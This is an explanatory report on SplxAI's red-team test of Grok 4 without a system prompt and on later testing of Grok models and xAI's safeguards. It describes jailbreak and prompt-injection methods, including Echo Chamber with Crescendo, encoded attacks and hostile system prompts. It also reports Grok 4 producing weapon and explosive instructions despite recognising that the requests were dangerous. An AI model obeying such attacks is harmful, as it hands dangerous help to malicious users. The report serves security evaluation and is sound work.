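# SplxAI's July 2025 red-team test of Grok 4 without a system prompt

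## What did SplxAI test in July 2025, and what did it report?

In *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), published on 14 July 2025, the AI security firm SplxAI reported that the language model Grok 4 resisted almost none of the firm's simulated attacks when it ran without a system prompt. A system prompt is text before the user's message that tells a model how to behave. After SplxAI added a short one, the model scored between 86 and 99 out of 100 in each of the three categories the firm reported.

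Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had released Grok 4 five days earlier, on 9 July. In the launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI called it the most intelligent model in the world. Paying subscribers could use it immediately, and developers could send it text and build products on it through a programming interface (API). xAI advertised "enterprise-grade security and compliance" for the API, citing certifications that mostly concern the handling of customers' data. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4* (2025) that users could neither read that text nor switch it off.

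On 8 July, the day before Grok 4's launch, Grok 3 posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X, CBS News reported in *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*. xAI apologised and blamed an update with outdated code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. SplxAI gave the episode as a reason for its test but mistakenly attributed it to Grok 4.

### Three places for a safeguard

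Developers can use refusal training, a system prompt or filters to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines such requests whatever the system prompt says. A system prompt does not change the model and relies on it to follow instructions. An input filter is a separate classifier that blocks certain requests before the model answers them, and some products also filter the answers. SplxAI's *System Prompt Hardening* (2024) compared filters to a firewall between the user and the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) later listed safety training, a system prompt and input filters as separate safeguards.

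Of the three, the system prompt is the easiest for a customer to leave out. A program that calls a model through an API sends a set of messages, each labeled with a role, and the system prompt is an optional one. In a consumer app, the company behind the app supplies it. If a developer using the API doesn't supply one, the model gets only the user's words from the caller. It is ordinary to leave it out. For example, when Willison tried Grok 4 on 10 July, his one-line command contained a request for a drawing and no system prompt.

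SplxAI called the model without a system prompt the "raw model". The phrase can mislead a little, because it describes only what the caller sent. Refusal training still applies, since it is part of the model, and filters may still run on the developer's servers. The developer can also put its own instructions ahead of the caller's, as xAI described doing for a related coding model in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). A test of the raw model therefore mainly tests refusal training, along with any filters or instructions the developer has in place at the time.

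### How SplxAI ran the test

SplxAI carried out the attacks with Probe, its own product for automated red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. The product consists of many separate probes, each of which looks for one vulnerability, such as a tendency to reveal confidential instructions. SplxAI's platform manual from the period sets out how a probe works:

- A language model writes the attacks, starting from a database that SplxAI fills from hacking contests, open-source data and its own research.
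- Each attack combines a "strategy" (the order of the messages, and whether a later conversation builds on an earlier one), a "red teamer" (instructions for wording the attack) and a "variation" (a change to the finished text, for example encoding it so that a filter will miss it).
- The platform marks the test case as failed if the attack found the vulnerability and as passed if it did not. A broken connection counts as an error.

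SplxAI refers to jailbreaks and prompt injections throughout its account. A jailbreak is a message written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker slips hostile instructions into the model's input so that the model follows them instead of doing its real task.

To test Grok 4, SplxAI first wrote a system prompt for a finance chatbot. It then used its Prompt Hardening tool to make a stronger version. Finally, it used its Probe product to run more than 1,000 distinct attack scenarios, with Grok 4 in three conditions.

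Grok 4 had no system prompt in the first condition, which SplxAI thought represented hobbyists' scripts and misconfigured developer keys. The second condition used the basic system prompt, a short set of guardrails like those an average software company deploys, to represent a standard production chatbot. The third used the hardened system prompt to represent a best-practice deployment at a large company. The condition without a system prompt made the headlines, but by SplxAI's own account it is the least typical of businesses that serve customers.

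The hardening tool takes the attacks that succeeded, rewrites the system prompt to counter them, and tests again until the model resists them. It also plants "canary traps", which in security work usually means marker text that reveals a leak if it appears in an answer. SplxAI's 2024 article gives the example of an invented travel assistant whose original prompt was three sentences long and had no security rules. The tool turned this into a page of instructions telling the assistant to keep its instructions confidential, stay on the subject of its job, turn away encoded messages, and avoid naming competitors or linking to outside websites. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from about two-thirds (1,319 of 1,987) to 22% (353 of 1,610).

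SplxAI also ran its attacks on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. It published GPT-4o's scores only for the tests without a system prompt, so readers cannot use its results to compare Grok 4 and GPT-4o with a system prompt, as a business would normally set them up.

### The scores

All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model and condition | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
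|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no system prompt | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic system prompt | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened system prompt | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

Broadly, security covers attacks that extract confidential material or take control of the chatbot, and safety covers harmful content. The numbers are close to pass rates, but SplxAI gives more weight to failures it considers riskier, according to its manual *Model Benchmarks*.

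In *Business Alignment*, another part of the manual, SplxAI describes the business alignment probes as checks on whether a chatbot follows its owner's rules: keeping to the brand's tone, handling requests outside its job, and not promising refunds or contracts that nobody authorised. A model without a system prompt has no such rules to follow, so the two zeros in that column are expected and give almost no information about either model.

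Grok 4 scored far below GPT-4o on security and safety when neither had a system prompt. GPT-4o did badly too, with about a third of the available points for security and under a fifth for safety. SplxAI concluded that GPT-4o "keeps a basic grip" on critical behaviour while Grok 4 shows significant lapses. "Basic grip" is generous to GPT-4o, but the ranking is clear enough, because GPT-4o refused these attacks some of the time and Grok 4 hardly ever did.

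SplxAI reported that more than 99% of prompt injections succeeded against the raw model, with Grok 4 following the attacker's instructions and giving away restricted data. It attributed this figure to internal test data and did not give the number of attempts. It also described a jailbreak that had been public for more than a year, which gave developers plenty of time to train against it. On the third test run, Grok 4 responded to this jailbreak with a long answer containing profanity, violent instructions and directions for making an explosive device. This is a single case, but it suggests that an attacker needed little skill.

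### What the basic prompt did

According to SplxAI's table, adding a basic system prompt, of the kind the company considers average, raised Grok 4's scores by 90.44 points for security, 98.39 for safety and 86.18 for business alignment. SplxAI's Prompt Hardening tool then added 2.86, 1.19 and 12.02 points. The basic prompt therefore accounted for about 97% of the total improvement in security and 99% of it in safety. These figures are less flattering to the tool than the post's title, which ends with "We Tested and Fixed Elon's New Model", and the line below it, where SplxAI credits the tool with raising alignment to 98%.

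The 98% in that line is the business alignment score, which covers brand and company policy. The safety score had already reached 98.81 before the tool made any changes.

In SplxAI's defense, when scores are already near the maximum, the remaining shortfall may be a better guide than the points gained. Hardening cut the finance chatbot's shortfall in business alignment from 13.82 points to 1.80, a real improvement for a bank whose chatbot might promise a customer something the bank cannot deliver. The security shortfall fell only from 9.26 points to 6.40, much less than the tool achieved with the travel assistant. This is probably because the travel assistant started with no security rules, whereas the finance chatbot's basic prompt already had some.

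SplxAI concluded that Grok can behave responsibly but "needs strict marching orders". It also concluded that "a few dozen lines of text" may be all that separates a chaotic model from a controlled one, provided that the people who write those lines refine them with feedback from attacks. The scores support the first conclusion but only partly support the second, because SplxAI used feedback from attacks to refine only the hardened prompt, and most of the gain came before that.

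In its 2024 article, SplxAI argued that tests of a bare model often reveal far more gaps than are relevant to the assistants that businesses build on it, and that testing the finished application is more useful. By that standard, the table's rows with a system prompt deserve more attention than the row without one, though that row still applies to anyone who calls the API without a system prompt.

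The trade publication CyberScoop covered the test on the day it came out, in *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake*. Its reporter, Derek B. Johnson, attributed the findings to Dorian Granoša, SplxAI's lead red-team researcher, and quoted both lessons in full. Johnson told businesses that Grok comes with a "bring your own security" disclaimer. He also reported that even light prompting had a big effect, and that the hardening tool brought only marginal improvements in security and safety. He did not mention business alignment, the one category in which hardening made a sizeable difference. The story was also timely because xAI announced on the same day that it would offer Grok to the US government.

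### SplxAI and its later owners

SplxAI sells security testing to organisations that deploy AI systems. Kristian Kamber and Ante Gojsalic founded the company in 2023 and raised about $9 million from investors, according to CyberScoop's *Zscaler adds more AI to its offerings with Splx acquisition* (2025). Its product page, *Automated AI Red Teaming*, advertises continuous simulated attacks, help with fixing the faults they uncover, and checks against security standards and laws such as the EU AI Act. The Grok 4 post was partly an advertisement. It recommended testing every model before use and hardening every system prompt, the two services that SplxAI had just demonstrated, and it invited readers to talk to the sales team. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it helps to explain why the post presented the firm's tool as necessary when a short, ordinary prompt had already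 mostly solved the problem.

The cloud security company Zscaler (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that it had bought SplxAI, by then calling itself SPLX, and would build the firm's red-teaming and prompt hardening products into Zscaler's platform. The companies did not disclose the price. Otto (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* that the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler on 23 November 2026. The deal still needs approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders, and the companies expect to complete it in the second half of CrowdStrike's 2028 fiscal year.

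## What do the scores measure, and do other tests agree?

Readers of SplxAI's post cannot check the Grok 4 scores. The firm left out the attacks, how many there were in each category, and the rule for deciding whether an answer counted as a failure. It also didn't say whether it repeated any attack, which matters because a language model can refuse a message once and answer it the next time.

Most of this information probably exists, but the public can't see it. SplxAI lets customers read the exact prompts behind each benchmark score. *Benchmarks*, SplxAI's guide for programmers, lists the passed and failed counts for each probe among the data available with an access key. According to SplxAI's manual, the platform can also number repeated attempts at the same attack and attach an explanation to each verdict. A customer could perhaps answer these questions in an afternoon.

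### How many attacks did Grok 4 resist?

If the scores were plain pass rates, 0.30% for security would fit one attack resisted out of 333, and 0.42% for safety would fit one out of 238. In a run of just over 1,000 attacks, those two categories would leave about 430 for business alignment, which is plausible.

This is an inference, and GPT-4o's scores are evidence against it. Resisting 112 of the same 333 security attacks would give GPT-4o 33.63%, and resisting 113 would give 33.93%, but SplxAI reported 33.78%. GPT-4o's safety score of 18.04% doesn't fit any total near 238 attacks either. The totals may have been larger (three attacks in 1,000 also makes 0.30%), or SplxAI's extra weight for riskier failures may have shifted the scores. According to SplxAI's *Overview Page*, category scores also depend on how severe and how likely each failure is.

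The exact number of attacks Grok 4 resisted can't be calculated from a weighted score, but it was probably small. A score that close to zero means that Grok 4 resisted a handful of attacks at most, unless the ones it resisted carried almost no weight.

### What a test without a system prompt can find

Some security tests, like those for business alignment, make little sense without a system prompt. One of SplxAI's most heavily weighted probes is for context leakage, where an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal confidential text from its system prompt, and a model without a system prompt has no such text to reveal.

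Later that summer the firm, by then calling itself SPLX, acknowledged in *Can Claude Opus 4.1 Be Secured for Enterprise Use?* (2025) that it could not test for context leakage or talk about competitors without a system prompt. It repeated the point in September in *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025).

SplxAI's July claim that more than 99% of prompt injections worked and that the raw model leaked restricted data is hard to interpret because the model had no system prompt. It's unclear what restricted data it had, and it had no task for an injection to interfere with except doing what the user asked. SplxAI may have put both a task and a secret in the user's message, which would be a fair test, but it didn't describe doing so. If it didn't do this, some of the "successful" injections may just be the model doing what its only user asked. The harmful-content results don't have this problem,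 since a model shouldn't explain how to build a bomb with or without a system prompt.

SPLX also disclosed that it ran a broader set of probes once a basic system prompt was in place. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 78.61 for security without a system prompt and 53.27 with the basic one. SPLX wrote that "the drop isn't a failure", because the prompt had allowed it to use more advanced probes. Comparing scores with and without the prompt can therefore mix the prompt's effect with a change in the test. If SplxAI did the same with Grok 4 in July, the model's 90-point gain probably came on a harder test and understates how much the basic prompt helped.

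The basic prompt's scores, 90.74 for security and 98.81 for safety, are more informative than the hardened prompt's, because the tool had tuned only the hardened prompt on earlier attacks. Scores on those same attacks show that the tool fixed weaknesses it had already found, but they are poor evidence of how the prompt handles new attacks. The platform generates attacks afresh, so the wording of some may have been new, but SplxAI didn't report holding any back for a final check.

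### The same test on other models

SplxAI tested several other models over the next ten weeks. Three days after the Grok 4 post, it published *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025), which compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In August, as SPLX, it published *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), which also had new scores for GPT-4o, and *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025), on a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai.

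| Model | Published (2025) | Security, no prompt | Security, basic prompt | Security, hardened prompt | Safety, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14 July | 0.30 | 90.74 | 93.60 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14 July | 33.78 | not published | not published | 18.04 |
| Kimi K2 | 17 July | 1.55 | 44.56 | 59.52 | 4.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 July | 34.63 | 67.98 | 83.69 | 39.72 |
| GPT-5 | 8 August | 2.26 | 43.27 | 55.40 | 13.57 |
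| GPT-4o | 8 August | 81.95 | 52.37 | 94.40 | 20.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 11 August | 1.64 | 54.11 | 95.48 | 5.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 78.61 | 53.27 | 87.61 | 26.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22 September | 50.42 | 41.07 | 72.60 | 12.26 |

Grok 4 had the lowest raw security score by a small margin. Kimi K2 scored 1.25 points higher, which would be about four attacks in 333, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest flagship, scored two points higher than Grok 4. No model in the series reached 40 for safety without a system prompt. Near-zero security scores were fairly common on this test, though someone who read only the July post would have thought Grok 4 was uniquely bad.

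With the basic prompt, Grok 4 had the highest security score of the series, almost 23 points above Claude Sonnet 4 in second place. One possible explanation is that Grok 4 followed instructions very closely, obeying the system prompt when there was one and the attacker when there wasn't. The scores fit that explanation but can't establish it, partly because the basic prompt may have varied between tests. SPLX based the one for GLM-4.5 on the instructions that software companies in finance usually write. Its GPT-5 post described the basic prompt inconsistently, as a minimal safety instruction in one place and as OpenAI's own internal layer in another.

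The two results for GPT-4o are a bigger problem. Its raw security score rose from 33.78 in July to 81.95 less than four weeks later, while its raw safety score only rose from 18.04 to 20.06. SPLX didn't explain the jump. It seems more likely that SPLX changed its security probes or their weights than that OpenAI updated the model, because an update that more than doubled the model's resistance to security attacks would probably have raised the safety score more.

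The basic prompt's effects fit that guess. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's security score in July but lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. But GPT-5 and GLM-4.5 still scored near zero in August without a system prompt, so any change to the test helped only some models. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether it would have helped Grok 4. The July gap between Grok 4 and GPT-4o was about 33 points, smaller than the later 48-point change in GPT-4o's own score.

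The posts also show signs of haste. One of the main takeaways about Kimi K2, that Claude with no system prompt beat Kimi's hardened safety score, contradicts SplxAI's own table, which has Claude at 39.72 and Kimi at 82.70.

### Jailbreaks by other testers

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, also found Grok 4 easy to jailbreak. It sent the model 100 jailbreak prompts through xAI's API and scored the answers by hand. *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports that 90% of the answers were unsafe. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about six points either way. Grok 3 had a similar weakness. In an earlier Holistic AI audit, it resisted one of 37 jailbreaks, while DeepSeek R1 resisted 12 and OpenAI's o1 resisted all of them.

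Zekun Wu, a researcher at Holistic AI, blamed current AI development more generally in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025), comparing it to repainting a rusty car. This explanation fits SPLX's low scores for other models, but not o1's perfect result.

Promptfoo, which makes open-source red-teaming software, ran more than 1,600 probes in 39 categories, and its *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) gives an average pass rate of 28.2%. Grok 4 failed every probe in two collections of prompt injections, which matches SplxAI's figure of more than 99%. It passed only 11% of the probes about child exploitation and sexual crime, and did best, at 64%, against attempts to extract training data through repetition.

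Promptfoo published two conflicting sets of pass rates for its four broad groups of tests. For security and access control, for example, one is 50% and the other is 77%. The lower set looks right because, combined with the published failure counts, it implies about 1,700 probes in total, while the higher set implies more than 2,200. With either set, Grok 4 passed a far larger share of Promptfoo's probes than of SplxAI's.

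Researchers at NeuralTrust jailbroke Grok 4 within two days of its release by combining two known methods over several messages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*. Echo Chamber plants suggestions early in a conversation to influence later answers, and Crescendo makes each request slightly more extreme than the one before. The combination succeeded in 67% of attempts to get instructions for an incendiary weapon, 50% for an illegal drug and 30% for toxins. The magazine didn't report the number of attempts.

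NeuralTrust's opening messages failed at first because they were too direct and triggered Grok 4's safeguards, so the researchers had to make them subtler. This is the detail that fits least well with SplxAI's claim that a simple, single-sentence message could lead Grok into forbidden territory "with no resistance at all".

The OECD's international monitor of AI incidents lists the attack as *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025). The OECD classed the harmful output itself as a realised harm, which seems a stretch for a test that researchers ran on purpose. Attacks like this one, which run over several messages, succeeded at least some of the time against every frontier model tested in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026). Even the most resistant, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, failed 7.89% of the time.

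A success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tried to account for this by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given domain, and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5, a successor to Grok 4, did not. Unlike SplxAI's raw scores, a cost estimate can distinguish between models that can all eventually be jailbroken.

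### Plain harmful requests

The evidence is much more mixed for undisguised harmful requests. Besides its jailbreaks, Holistic AI sent Grok 4 two sets of 100 plain requests. It judged 11% of the answers unsafe in the set on ordinary harmful topics, such as misinformation and bias, and 15% in the set on openly malicious ones, such as hate speech, violence and fraud. Grok 4 therefore handled at least 85% of each set safely, which is very hard to reconcile with a safety score of 0.42 unless SplxAI used a different kind of attack.

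Stanford University's HELM Safety results support the same conclusion. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues' *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced this set of five benchmarks, which are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists Grok 4 at 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and at 0.96 on AnthropicRedTeam, another of the benchmarks. HELM ran SimpleSafetyTests without a system prompt, according to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, so the test condition was close to SplxAI's.

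Grok 4 did far worse on HarmBench, which covers subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. It scored 0.40, the lowest of the six models with results, while GPT-5 scored 0.98. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* explains that HELM gives the model these requests directly, without the original benchmark's 16 attack methods, so Grok 4 did badly even without a jailbreak. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), Grok 4 also scored 0.40 on AIR-Bench, a different Stanford benchmark, and came last of eight models.

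GPT-5's results help explain the conflict. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on HarmBench but got 13.57 out of 100 for safety from SPLX without a system prompt. SPLX disguises its attacks, using methods that include encoded text and invented scenarios, and a model that refuses a plain request may well answer a disguised one. The raw safety score is therefore best read as a measure of resistance to disguised attacks. Grok 4 refused many plain requests, so its score of 0.42 does not mean that it answered more than 99% of ordinary harmful requests. It was still weaker than its main competitors on plain requests, by a wide margin on some subjects.

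Timing might also account for some of the difference. HELM published the version with these scores on 2 October 2025, and xAI could have changed its safeguards since July.

### Which tests used xAI's own prompt?

Hardly any of these testers described their set-up fully. Neither Holistic AI, which used the API, nor Promptfoo said whether it supplied a system prompt. Infosecurity Magazine didn't report whether NeuralTrust used the API or the Grok app. The distinction matters because the app comes with xAI's own system prompt, and xAI later reported refusal results for the API and the web version separately.

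One test almost certainly did run with xAI's prompt. Its author described it in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The post mentions a $30 subscription, searches of X and a visible summary of the model's reasoning, which suggest that the test used the Grok app.

The author tested Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July and avoided elaborate jailbreaks. The most complicated tricks were telling the model to ignore extraneous instructions and adding that a request was for educational purposes. Grok 4 still gave detailed answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, an illegal drug and self-harm, and wrote extremist propaganda. In several cases its reasoning summary described the request as dangerous or illegal, but it answered anyway. The author reported that by 15 July xAI had begun to block certain queries by keyword,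 but that the blocks stopped none of the methods in the post.

The post shows that a paying user could get seriously harmful material in several categories with very little effort. This doesn't necessarily contradict Holistic AI's finding that the model handled most plain requests safely. The post describes only successful requests and doesn't report how many Grok 4 refused, so it can't be used to calculate how often the model answered. The author also chose wording that worked; the request about self-harm, for example, never mentioned it directly.

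The post also casts doubt on SplxAI's conclusion that a short system prompt mostly solves the problem. The Grok app almost certainly had a system prompt on those two days, and it still gave these answers. SplxAI's basic prompt contained guardrails for a finance chatbot, which has a narrow job and can refuse nearly everything else. xAI couldn't simply copy that approach, because a general assistant has to answer questions about chemistry, medicine and war. Grok 4's safety score of 98.81 as a bank's chatbot is therefore weak evidence about how it would behave in xAI's own app.

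## Where did Grok 4's safeguards sit, and how did xAI change them?

By August 2025, Grok 4 relied heavily on a system prompt to refuse harmful requests. In the Grok 4 model card, dated 20 August, xAI wrote that putting its refusal policy there "greatly reduces" the rate at which the model answers such requests. Under the policy, Grok 4 should decline when a user clearly intends serious harm, such as violent crime, fraud, hacking or child sexual exploitation. The policy places extra emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

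xAI's explanation is that Grok 4 reasons over the policy before it answers. The company saw the model work through the policy explicitly in its intermediate text, and found that it then refused far more harmful requests. Adding a warning about jailbreaks to the prompt made common jailbreaks much less effective.

This fits SplxAI's July result, in which a short system prompt raised Grok 4's security score from near zero to above 90. The two companies used different prompts and attacks, but both found that Grok 4 refused much more often when a system prompt told it to.

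xAI didn't publish an answer rate for Grok 4 without the prompt, so nobody outside the company can say how large the reduction was. With the prompt, the rate was about zero. Without it, 10% and 90% would both fit xAI's description.

The closest before-and-after figures measure lying, not answers to dangerous requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which covers a cheaper model related to Grok 4, reports results from MASK, a benchmark of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut the rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned first, but only from 63% to 54% when it didn't. This pattern supports xAI's view that the prompt works largely through the model's reasoning.

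Refusal training probably contributed much less to Grok 4's safeguards. The card mentions safety training, but its account of how xAI trained Grok 4 doesn't include refusal training. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published with the card, xAI wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without safety-specific training data, and that it was still developing training methods to make their resistance robust.

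### Who controls each safeguard?

A deployer's system prompt protects the deployer from its users. If a bank builds a chatbot on Grok 4, the bank writes the system prompt and its customers can only send messages. The bank wants the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so it has good reason to keep the prompt, and SplxAI's advice to write a good one fits its situation.

Someone who wants help with a weapon can buy API access instead of using a bank's application, and then leave out the system prompt. SplxAI's no-prompt condition mostly represented accidents, but a malicious customer can create it on purpose. Banks can harden their own prompts, but those prompts don't restrict a customer who uses the API directly.

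Protecting the public from this customer takes safeguards that xAI controls:

- The customer can't leave out refusal training, although a jailbreak may still get around it.
- xAI can put a fixed prompt of its own in front of whatever the customer sends. The customer can't delete it but can write instructions that contradict it, so it works only if the model gives xAI's text priority.
- Filters can work even when a jailbreak has fooled the model, but they cover only the subjects xAI has chosen. For Grok 4, xAI named biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples, while for hacking it considered the refusal policy sufficient.

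xAI can also close an account, but only after it has noticed the misuse.

The condition without a system prompt is the most relevant to public safety of the three SplxAI tested. Grok 4's near-zero scores suggest that in July none of the safeguards xAI controlled did much to stop disguised attacks through the API.

An outside tester often can't tell which safeguard stopped a request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, which introduced a safety index on 1 December 2026, tries to address this by distinguishing API refusals from model refusals.

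### The August 2025 figures

xAI's first reported fix was the ineffective keyword blocking of mid-July. The August card described filters that use a model to recognise harmful requests, and it gave very low answer rates for the whole system.

xAI had written a set of requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes, and used another model to judge whether Grok 4 refused them. The answer rate was 0.00 for both the API and the web version. Jailbreaks in the user's message raised it to 0.01 on the web and left it at 0.00 through the API. Jailbreaks in the system prompt, which only API customers can write, produced a rate of 0.01.

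Two public benchmarks tested Grok 4 as an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. AgentHarm tests whether a model will complete openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment. Grok 4 complied with 14% of them without any jailbreak, although it refused nearly every harmful request in chat under the same refusal policy. AgentDojo gives the model a legitimate task and plants hostile instructions in its surroundings, for example to make it send an email or leak private data. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

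Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, got a result very different from the chat figures. About a week after the card appeared, Grok 4 still complied with his direct request for help making a chemical weapon, but by early September it refused. His quick tests suggested that xAI was now blocking some words in the input and the model itself sometimes refused when it recognised a harmful request.

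This was a single request, so it can't show how often Grok 4 failed. It is still awkward for xAI, because its filters were supposed to cover chemical weapons on every product. Stein-Perlman wondered whether xAI's test requests were unrealistic, perhaps because they all made the user's harmful intent explicit. That is plausible, since xAI chose requests with clear intent and a person who wants a weapon needn't explain why. Another possible explanation is that the card described safeguards that hadn't yet reached all users, since xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to its system prompt in late August.

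### The 1-in-20 threshold

Under its August framework, xAI can release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The queries come from an internal benchmark on biology and chemistry, which xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The limit doesn't cover hacking, fraud or most of the other crimes in the refusal policy.

Stein-Perlman objected that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, and didn't report whether Grok 4 had met it. More fundamentally, he objected to measuring an average over a fixed list of requests, because an attacker who finds one jailbreak that works nearly every time can keep using it, even if the model resists most others. He wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards, and to watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly. He also thought misuse through an API was a fairly small problem compared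 with other risks from AI.

The objection to averages seems right. This kind of threshold can catch a model with almost no safeguards, which would have been useful in July 2025, but it can't show that a determined attacker will fail.

### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 with two changes. It trained the model on demonstrations of correct refusals, and it placed a fixed safety prompt before every API conversation. If the caller supplied a system prompt, xAI appended it to the safety prompt. Callers could add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content, but xAI trained the model not to follow instructions that broke the policy. The company had described a similar arrangement for its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in August.

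After this change, API calls included xAI's instructions even when the caller supplied no system prompt, so a malicious customer could no longer avoid those instructions by leaving the prompt out. Anyone who repeated SplxAI's no-prompt test on Grok 4 Fast would have been testing the model together with xAI's instructions.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on 17 November, was the first to measure the filters separately. The new input filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and none of those about chemistry. When the requests included a prompt injection, it missed 20% and 12%. A miss doesn't mean that the user gets an answer, because the model may still refuse. To keep the answer rate for the disguised biology requests below 1 in 20, though, the model would have to refuse more than three-quarters of those that got past the filter.

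xAI also disclosed a mistake in the Grok 4.1 card. It had described its refusal test as covering six languages, but the results in its earlier cards came from the English prompts alone. The zeros for Grok 4 therefore don't show how it handled harmful requests in Chinese or Arabic, for example. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. xAI warned against comparing these figures with the old ones, so they don't show that Grok 4.1 was weaker.

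The table gives the rates that xAI reported in its cards for four models, where lower is safer.

| Model and card date | Harmful requests answered | With a user jailbreak | AgentHarm | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API (August 2025) | 0.00 (English only) | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning (September 2025) | 0.00 (English only) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning (November 2025) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
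| Grok 4.20, single agent (April 2026) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Grok 4.1 appears to do better with jailbreaks than without them, probably because xAI counted only the cases where a jailbreak got the model to answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt in place. Readers can see how the filter performed, but they still can't separate the effect of refusal training from that of the prompt.

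### Grok 4.20 and hostile system prompts

With Grok 4.20, xAI moved the reasoning about its refusal policy into training. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, says xAI trained the model on examples that reason about the policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to help it better distinguish the two. A model trained this way should depend less on a policy in its prompt.

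In chat, Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the harmful requests, this time in all six languages, and jailbreaks raised the share it answered to 2% at most.

The agent results were much worse. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, about twice Grok 4's rate. AgentDojo's hostile instructions succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4. xAI didn't explain the AgentDojo figure, and wrote in the same passage that its safety training greatly improves robustness. One possible reason is that xAI had tested Grok 4 with a protective prompt, whereas the Grok 4.20 card doesn't mention one for this test. If so, much of the earlier models' resistance may have come from the prompt.

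xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a tool builds detailed scenarios that pressure the model into misbehaving. It included older models for comparison:

| Cooperation with misuse | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Agent tasks | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| With a hostile system prompt | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

xAI called the rise to 0.32 a side effect of better instruction-following. A model that obeys system prompts more closely is easier for an honest business to control and easier for a malicious one to misuse. This is a real cost of relying on prompts, and SplxAI's test couldn't have found it, because all of its system prompts were meant to make Grok 4 safer.

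Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 14% of the audit's chat scenarios but answered almost none of the requests in xAI's standard refusal test. This supports Stein-Perlman's suspicion that the standard test was too easy.

### Grok 4.6 and 4.7

xAI, by now part of SpaceX and also trading as SpaceXAI, began a new family of models with Grok 4.5 in the summer of 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August and revised five days later, describes layers of safeguards and starts with training. System prompts come next. Input and topical filters apply only on "some deployment surfaces", and the company doesn't specify which, so a reader can't tell whether they cover the API. For Grok 4, xAI had reported filters on every product.

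The refusal test is harder than the one in the Grok 4 card because its requests range from openly harmful to well disguised. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.93% of them, compared with 1.10% for Grok 4.5. It refused every dangerous request in the company's internal biology and chemistry sets, where Grok 4.5 had failed to refuse 2% to 3%.

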